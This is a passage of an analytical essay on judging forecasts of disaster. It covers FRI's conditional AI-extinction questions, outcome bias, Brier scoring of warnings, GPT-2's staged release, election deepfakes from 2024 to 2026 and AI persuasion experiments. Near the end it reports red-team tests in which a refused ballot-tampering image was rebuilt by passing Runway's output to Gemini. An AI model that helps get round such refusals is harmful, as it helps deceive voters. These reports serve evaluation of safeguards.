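*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that people disagree about AI risk partly because they assume different responses without saying so. Conditional questions can make these assumptions explicit, even when they can't measure a policy's effect.

After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked many of its participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this condition and six times with it, so different expectations about when the technology will arrive seem to explain only part of the gap. The condition didn't specify how people would respond to the technology, so the result doesn't directly test the suggestion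 about hidden assumptions.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study, looked for events that would change people's minds. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would raise or lower it. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters quickly rated each one, and the researchers chose a smaller set for more careful forecasts.

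They valued a question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer could be expected to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is zero when the outcome is certain and greatest when *p* is 50%. Suppose a person's probability of extinction is now *p*, and would become *y* if the event in the question happened and *n* if it did not. If the event has probability *c*, the value of the question is

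1 − [*c*H(*y*) + (1 − *c*)H(*n*)] / H(*p*).

A question scores highly only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's mind.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that resolve later, theirs were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

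The comparison favoured the new questions because the researchers had selected most of them for their value, partly using quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters, but had selected the platform questions for popularity. A few strong opinions also had a large effect. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, housing or other basic parts of life. Its average value was 3.55%, but would have been about 0.5% without one person, whose answers gave it a value of 25%. That person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which means that half of the total risk they estimated came from this unlikely scenario.

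The superforecasters' highest-rated question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. Its rank was also due to one strong opinion. But its wording is useful for testing warnings, because it makes the failure to respond part of the event. If the disaster led to effective safeguards, the question would resolve as "no".

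Another question can be misread in the same way as the regulation example. It asked whether the world would still lack a demonstrably aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. On average, the superforecasters thought a "yes" would make extinction slightly less likely. A world without an aligned system may be one in which nobody has built such a powerful system at all, so they presumably did not mean that failing to align AI makes it safer. The experts, who were already far more worried, thought a "yes" would raise the risk by about half, and found this question the most informative of those they rated.

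People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Many of the forecasters initially contradicted themselves. For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if it happens, can't also put the total risk of extinction at 1%, because those two answers imply at least 2%. The survey software checked for this mistake and prompted people to revise. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to spend time making forecasts, and only 11 did.

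McCaslin and colleagues propose a test that can be run before 2100. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can ask the same people for a new probability of extinction and compare it with the one they had said they would give in that case. If AI systems have shut many people out of basic services by then, the experts who rated that question should roughly double their estimates, while most of the superforecasters should hardly change theirs.

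## Judging forecasters: experiments on hindsight and rules for scoring

Forecasters in a tournament know beforehand how the organisers will score them, but people who warn the public about a danger usually have no agreed rules, and observers judge them afterwards by what happened. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1970s and have found that people often get it wrong, even when they are trying to be fair.

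### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

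The students knew everything the physician had known, so the outcome gave them no information about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, though they had rated the successful decisions higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online and found an effect of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. One likely reason for the larger effect is that each person saw only one version of the case, whereas many of the students in the original study remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed a difference of 0.64 standard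 deviations, though the margin of error was wide.

Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that she decided badly. People judging a warning rarely know the true odds either, so an uneventful year should lower their estimate of the danger by the amount Bayes' rule gives. None of these experiments involved a warning, but they suggest that people will also think less of the warner for reasons the evidence doesn't justify.

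Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments gives little reason to expect that people would judge decisions more fairly if they could see what would have happened otherwise. In one case, a man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300, though he could not have foreseen either result. Similarly, voters would probably think worse of the engineer who recommended a levee if they had proof that a flood would have missed their town anyway, even if the chance of a flood had been 40%.

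A related error is hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew an outcome overestimated the probability that others would give it without that knowledge. After a quiet year, people may similarly remember never having taken the warning seriously. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, cite experiments in which asking people to explain how the opposite could have happened helped limit both biases.

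### Near misses before hurricanes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) gave people hypothetical decisions about floods and storms. Those who knew about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study about whether to evacuate, the researchers varied the probability of hurricane damage, and the near miss still had a strong effect. According to a Newswise press release about the research, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts reacted the same way as the public.

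How people react to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that they are safe, and "vulnerable" if it reminds them how close the disaster came. People with information about vulnerable near misses are more likely to protect themselves. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that near misses without obvious damage made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. The optimism helped to explain why they took fewer precautions.

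Evidence from real evacuations is less worrying, and suggests that one apparent false alarm need not destroy public trust. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on how people responded to Fran.

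A successful response tends to look like a resilient near miss, because it leaves no damage to remind anyone of the danger. People who want to keep a precaution have good reason to publicise any evidence of how close the harm came, such as a blocked attack or a test that a system failed.

### What voters reward

Politicians have more reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no measurable effect on the party's vote share. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief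 and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in one election cycle and about $15 in total. Both figures are uncertain, and the standard error implies a range of roughly $2 to $13 for the first. They are also averages, so an additional dollar would have prevented less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

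The preparedness paradox could explain the voting pattern, since voters can't observe the damage that the spending prevented. But Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, for example as compensation for lost crops. Grants to local governments for clearing debris gained no votes, although people could see the results, so voters may simply like receiving money. Preparedness money that went directly to individuals would help separate the two explanations, but the estimate for such payments is too imprecise to show whether voters reward them.

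Later research gives a more favourable picture of voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who argue that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience with disasters. These findings are compatible with the voting data, because people may support preparedness in general without knowing whether their president paid for any.

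### Excuses and blame

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts whose forecasts failed often defended their reasoning. For example, an expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could say that it almost did, because the 1995 referendum failed by little more than one percentage point. Experts used such defences more when they had been wrong than when they had been right, and they changed their minds less than their earlier answers implied they should.

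Four of the defences match possible explanations of an uneventful outcome:

| Defence | Explanation it relies on | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The conditions for my forecast were not met" | The response worked | Harm among people who did not respond, or a trial of the precaution |
| "Something unexpected intervened" | An unrelated change removed the threat | A specific event that came before the harm was due and could have stopped it |
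| "It almost happened" | Luck prevented the harm | Records of how close it came, such as a bomb that failed to explode |
| "It will still happen" | The harm is late | A known reason for the delay, and a new deadline |

A convenient defence can still be true, so it is unfair to reject all of them. It is better to check whether the forecaster applies the same standard to her successes. If she says she was almost right about Quebec, she should also admit she was almost wrong when a forecast comes true by one percentage point. Tetlock found that experts were much less willing to admit they were almost wrong than to claim they were almost right.

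Some experts also said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating the danger would have been worse. That may justify a precaution, but it doesn't make an inflated probability accurate.

Tetlock and Mellers describe how outsiders' judgments can be equally unhelpful. After an intelligence agency misses a threat, critics demand more warnings, so the agency lowers its threshold for issuing them. This produces false alarms, other critics accuse it of crying wolf, and it raises the threshold back up. They call this "accountability ping-pong". Their examples are American agencies' failure to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the warnings about Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

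Changing the threshold doesn't make an agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Suppose it detects 60 of every 100 real threats and raises a false alarm about 20 of every 100 imaginary ones. Lowering its threshold might increase detections to 80 but false alarms to 40. Better forecasting would mean detecting 80 with only 20 false alarms.

Agencies can also avoid blame by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers note that readers may take "could" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so an agency that says something "could" happen can claim success whatever the outcome. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) adds that working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate.

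### A procedure for scoring warnings

A fairer procedure would score each part of a forecast against the relevant evidence. Suppose an engineer says in January that a dam has a 70% chance of failing in the spring floods unless the town lowers the reservoir. A sceptic puts the chance at 5%, also assuming the reservoir stays full. The town lowers the reservoir in March, and the dam holds.

A scorer should begin with the original wording, not a later summary or headline. If the engineer mentioned no condition, she made a prediction. She scores 0.49 because the dam held, and she can't add a condition afterwards. If she said "unless", she gave a warning, and this score doesn't apply. When the text is ambiguous, as Report 9 was, the scorer should count a condition that anyone reading the whole passage would have seen, but also record that the wording was unclear.

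The next step is to score forecasts of early signs that the response could not have affected. Suppose the engineer gave an 80% chance that test drilling in February would find water seeping through the dam, the sceptic gave 20%, and the drillers found it. The engineer scores 0.04 and the sceptic 0.64. Tests of embedded chips before 2000 were an early sign of this kind, because they showed how rarely an unrepaired chip failed. The gradings of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 also belong in this step, insofar as they cover a period before laboratories paused work over safety.

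The next step is to score each person's forecast of whether the town would act. The engineer may have put the chance at 30% and the sceptic at 80%. Forecasters with sleepwalk bias will do badly on this question. The engineer and the sceptic should each also have said how likely the dam was to fail if the town did act, because that forecast can be scored in the ordinary way.

The remaining claim is about what would have happened with a full reservoir. Independent investigators can estimate this with the methods used to measure averted harm, such as comparing the dam with similar ones or simulating the flood. They should choose their method before they know which side the result will support, and report a range.

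The same rules apply to the sceptic. If her 5% had assumed that the town would act, she would score well for predicting what happened, but she would get no credit for a claim about a full reservoir, because she never made one.

The results might look like this:

| Claim | Engineer | Sceptic | Finding | Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling will find seepage | 80% | 20% | It did | 0.04 and 0.64 |
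| The town will lower the reservoir | 30% | 80% | It did | 0.49 and 0.04 |
| The dam will fail with a lowered reservoir | 5% | 1% | It held | 0.0025 and 0.0001 |
| The dam would fail with a full reservoir | 70% | 5% | Estimated chance of 20% to 60% | Undecided |

The engineer judged the dam better and the sceptic judged the town better, but adding up their scores would hide this. The total would also depend on how many questions of each kind the scorer happened to ask. One dam can't show that either person is a good forecaster. As Tetlock and Mellers point out, an event forecast at 90% may not happen even if the forecast was sound, so scorers need many cases.

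### When the warner beats the sceptic

The last row is undecided because the estimated range includes the point at which the two forecasters would tie. Let *r* be the probability that the dam would have failed with a full reservoir. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* as

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The term *r*(1 − *r*) is the same for both people, so the one whose forecast is closer to *r* gets the better expected score. The warner at 70% therefore beats the sceptic at 5% only if *r* is above their midpoint,

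(0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 37.5%.

If *r* is exactly 37.5%, each has an expected score of 0.34.

A warner can therefore win even if the disaster would probably not have happened, but exaggeration makes winning harder. *r* would have to exceed 50% if she had said 95%, but only 17.5% if she had said 30%.

The investigators' range for the dam was 20% to 60%. At 20%, the expected scores are 0.41 for the warner and 0.18 for the sceptic, so the sceptic wins. At 60%, they are 0.25 and 0.54, so the warner wins. The middle of the range, 40%, would give the warner a narrow win, but if one more model had extended the range down to 10%, the middle would be 35% and the sceptic would win. The investigators should therefore name a winner only if the whole range is on one side of the midpoint between the two forecasts.

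The closer two forecasts are, the more precise an estimate usually has to be to show which was more accurate. For example, the 2022 tournament produced medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI. If these had been forecasts for a world that took no precautions, judging between them would require knowing whether the true figure was above or below their midpoint of about 1.7%. Nobody has a method that could reliably determine that.

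The scoring so far has treated a missed disaster and a false alarm as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that officials could also look at scores that give more weight to one kind of error. If a missed disaster counts ten times as much, the warner overtakes the sceptic at about 5.7% instead of 37.5%. However, this weighting rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 10% would get her best expected score by stating about 53%. It is safer to reward forecasters with the unweighted score and use the weights only to decide whether a precaution was worth taking.

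### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI's announcement listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of spam and abusive posts. It gave no probabilities or dates, and OpenAI said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision. Headlines that called the model "too dangerous to release" made this tentative warning sound much more certain.

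Some early signs supported the warning. Before the full release, researchers at Cornell found that readers often considered the model's articles credible, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. Keeping the full model private could not have changed what it was able to write, so these results are fair evidence that people could misuse it. They don't show how many people would want to, or whether the model would save them much work.

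OpenAI had also acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, and hoped that a delay would give people time to discuss the risks. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates built and published a model of the same size. Critics who expected the precaution to be short-lived were right, but OpenAI had not claimed that it would last.

Like the wine growers' decision to stop spraying, the full release in November removed the precaution and let everyone see what followed. No large fraud or disinformation campaign that relied on GPT-2 became public. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since machine-written text can be hard to recognise. In late 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to submit about 1,000 comments on a state health policy to a government website, and people could not reliably tell them from human comments. He told officials what he had done, but a lobbyist doing the same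 might have kept quiet. A large fraud would be harder to hide, because its victims would notice they had lost money.

OpenAI gave no number to score, but a hypothetical example shows how the evidence would count. Suppose a warner had given a 70% chance, and a sceptic 5%, that immediate full release would lead to large-scale harm within a year. If investigators now put that chance between 1% and 15%, the sceptic scores better, because the whole range is far below 37.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Doubling the upper figure to 30% would not change the result.

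The November release was an imperfect test because it did not recreate the conditions of February. By then people had heard nine months of warnings about machine-written text, and OpenAI had built a tool to detect it. But few people used such tools or changed their habits because of GPT-2, so these preparations are unlikely to have prevented a major harm.

Critics who said that GPT-2 itself would do little damage were therefore probably right. The lack of misuse can't confirm that the delay was a publicity stunt, as some critics said, because that is a claim about OpenAI's motives. Anyone who said that fraudsters and propagandists would never find language models useful was wrong, because both have since used more capable ones. OpenAI deserves credit for writing that such technology was making fake content cheaper to produce, but later misuse of better models doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

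Releasing a model in stages makes this kind of test less risky, because developers can look for misuse of a small version before publishing a larger one. This works only if misuse appears quickly enough for them to notice, and if the larger model has no dangerous abilities that the smaller one lacks entirely. Developers can't recall a model's parameters once people have copied them, so if the last stage had proved the warning right, OpenAI could not have restored the precaution.

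## Field observation: deepfakes in the 2024 elections and since

In 2024, five years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, worries about false news and impersonation returned on a much larger scale. Several of the world's biggest democracies held elections that year, and almost anyone could by then make deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos in which people appear to say or do things they never did. Many commentators expected serious damage. Little was found, and people still disagree about whether the response prevented it or the threat was smaller than the warnings suggested.

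### What people forecast for 2024

Commentators claimed that there would be many deepfakes, that the fakes would deceive voters, and that they would change who won. These claims are easy to confuse. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, which combines the claims about volume and deception. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying them.

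Other statements came closer to forecasting a changed result. GZERO Media's *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat* reports that Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, warned that a deepfake video could be the "October surprise" of the American campaign, a late shock that upsets the race. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in which "elections get screwed up". None of these quotations includes a probability, so nobody can give them a Brier score. It is also unclear whether the speakers had allowed for what technology companies and governments would do.

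Some sceptics also put their views on record in advance. In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In May 2024, as intersec (2024) reported, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect election results, and were more concerned about confusion and damage to trust in elections.

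### Three counts and their blind spots

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged that half of the cases, 39, were not meant to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he typed. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have made any of the deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

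They acknowledge that 78 is surprisingly few, and that the database may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. Such lists depend on somebody noticing a fake and reporting it, so they will miss fakes that fooled everyone or that people shared only in private. They also don't measure how many people believed each fake.

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. That is 17%, but the share among elections already held must have been higher. The institute's later reports covered the British, European and American votes. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the institute said that AI had not meaningfully affected results in 2024, mainly because it accounted for little of the misleading content and because people who consumed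 deepfakes often already agreed with them.

In the United States, the researchers found AI disinformation that spread widely, including networks of automated accounts posing as American voters. But DIGIT reported that they found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result. They could easily have missed a small effect, since many other things influence votes at the same time. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, describes the institute's call for social media companies to give researchers data on disinformation campaigns, which suggests that the researchers had lacked much of this data.

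Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could see more. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on its services during major elections. That total includes misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of election misinformation could have been higher. If only a fifth of the total was about politics, AI's share of the political part could have been almost 5%. The figure also covers only items that fact-checkers selected and recognised as AI-made, and it doesn't measure how many people saw them. Meta was reporting on its own performance.

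### What companies and governments did

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, dozens of technology companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), the accord covered fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote.

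OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main US tickets in the month before the vote. Meta's generator rejected 590,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden over the same month, according to Clegg. Neither figure counts averted deepfakes, because one person may try ten times, many people only want a joke, and anyone refused can try another tool. The refusals were also unreliable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested four popular image tools and found that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

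American states passed laws on political deepfakes, but according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), most of these laws only require people to disclose that they used AI.

The best-known penalty followed a January 2024 robocall in which an imitation of Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician. New Hampshire also charged the consultant with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

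### The case for successful prevention

Together, OpenAI and Meta refused about 840,000 requests in one month. If one in a thousand had led to a deceptive image that spread, there would have been 840 more such images, over ten times the number of cases *WIRED* found worldwide. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the number of requests shows that many people wanted such images.

The robocall showed how cheaply someone could imitate a president, but PolitiFact observes that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Fear of a $6 million fine may have deterred others. Meta also took down around 20 covert influence operations in 2024. Clegg says that Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news sites, largely stopped posting links to its websites on Meta's apps before the US election. The public was also worried. In a Pew poll, 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned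 that AI would be used to mislead people about the election.

On this reading, the counts were low because the warnings worked. Clegg's statement does not settle whether they did. He writes that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way", and also that Meta's policies "proved sufficient to reduce the risk".

### The case that the threat was overestimated

Sceptics think deepfakes would have achieved little even without safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so a fake appeals mainly to a candidate's existing opponents, and additional fakes compete for the same people's attention. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The Alan Turing Institute's research supports this argument, because it found that audiences often already agreed with what they saw.

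People who want to deceive voters also have older methods. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Researchers call these "cheap fakes". According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in the American campaign. AI also did not drive two of that campaign's most prominent falsehoods, the stories about immigrants eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief.

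Even people who see political messages rarely change their minds much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more in these elections than AI did.

The argument about cost is weaker than it looks because it compares only the price of a single fake. Making 10,000 different fakes aimed at local races would cost $3 million at $300 each, but only $10,000 at $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan showed that people could have made the known fakes without AI, but not that AI will never make larger campaigns affordable. They also point to earlier false alarms, including fears about deepfakes before the 2020 election and about Meta's release of the LLaMA language model in 2023. These false alarms are a good reason to distrust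 the next alarm, but they concerned weaker tools, so they are limited evidence about stronger ones.

### Where safeguards were weak or absent

The first of the five tests is whether deepfakes did more damage where safeguards were missing, as we would expect if safeguards were the main reason for the quiet year.

Refusals by AI models may have stopped many casual users, who want results in seconds, but they are an unlikely explanation for the lack of effective organised campaigns. A government or a well-funded campaign never needed the images that OpenAI refused to make. Open-weight models provide the clearest case, because people could run them without any refusals, yet Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no large-scale voter persuasion traced to LLaMA or other language models.

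Comparisons between countries also suggest that American rules and vigilance were not holding deepfakes down. Cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by about seven to one in the United States, by roughly ten to one at one Indian fact-checking organisation, and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. If the rules and vigilance had been working, deepfakes should have been more common relative to cheap fakes in Bangladesh, which voted a month before the Munich accord, but they were less common. However, the organisations counted in different ways, fewer people in Bangladesh may have been using AI tools, and the refusals that American companies built into their products also applied abroad.

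Slovakia's September 2023 election is harder for the sceptics to dismiss. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging it. Rules on campaigning just before an election made the recording harder to rebut. His party came second, but nobody has been able to establish whether the recording affected the result.

We know least about private messaging. Researchers can't search people's WhatsApp conversations, so a lack of reported deepfakes there is weak evidence that few existed. Clegg also says that influence operations moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that videos linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. That suggests Meta's measures worked on its own apps, but they may have done little to reduce the total across all platforms.

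The claim that deepfakes would change the results of the 2024 elections looks overstated. Safeguards probably reduced the number of casual fakes, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence is better on open tools, where people could easily make fakes and researchers could look for them, than on private messages.

### From 2025 to the midterms of 2026

The next year brought more AI into American campaigns but no major incident. In Utah, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of election results that had appeared before the polls closed. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes the policy analyst Isabel Linzer as saying that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up". Candidates were also growing more comfortable with AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025)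 describes an advertisement in which Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, used AI to show himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows.

AI advertisements then became common in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running total:

| Date in 2026 | AI advertisements identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
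| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | At least 220 | Over $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

The group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says that its totals are too low, because they rely on disclaimers, news reports and what trained coders can recognise. The group may also have searched harder in 2026 than in 2024, but that could hardly account for a more than 3,000-fold increase.

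The forecast of large volumes came true two years late and in an unexpected form. Most of the 2024 warnings were about hidden propagandists, but this material was paid advertising from candidates and their supporters. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to fool anyone. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which prominent left-wing Democrats, in Greek costume, hide inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Others were more deceptive. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) reports a fake video in which a former student seemed to accuse James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. In September, 69% of the advertisements on the Wesleyan list had no disclaimer about AI.

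More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Talarico won his race, as did Abdul El-Sayed, whom another AI advertisement had shown laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Democrats won heavily across the country, as polls had predicted, but the advertisements may still have had an effect. A Republican who lost by six points might have lost by seven without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The results do rule out an effect large enough to overcome the national swing in those races.

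Foreign operations also struggled. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. However, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the midterms.

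### Safeguards that weakened

Some of the 2024 precautions had lapsed by the midterms. This allows a rough version of another of the five tests, which is whether harm follows when a response stops. CNA reports that the US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025 and that Meta and other social media companies cut staff who keep their platforms safe.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six generators, OpenAI. It had become stricter, and ChatGPT answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had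 refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

One of these tests shows that a safeguard on a single product may achieve little. The researchers asked the image tool Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots. It drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back.

Fakes were therefore easier to make with some popular tools than they had been six months earlier, and nobody has reported a deepfake that decided a race. This again favours the view that the threat to results was overestimated, but it is only a partial test because other precautions had increased. About 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements by November, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had set up election units. The communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA it was "still too early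 to say" whether the safeguards had worked, and complained that researchers depend on social media companies for data.

### AI that argues with voters

There is now stronger evidence against the sceptics' claim that political messages persuade few people, though it concerns conversation, not deepfakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

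The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of humans. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

Their disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. In the fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group,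 and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Getting voters to take part may be harder than persuading them. The participants were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign got 2% of voters to hold one, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.26 points on the day of the conversation and 0.04 points months later, assuming voters react as the participants did. The experiments also measured opinions on policies, which change more easily than choice of candidate. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may talk to AI repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate.

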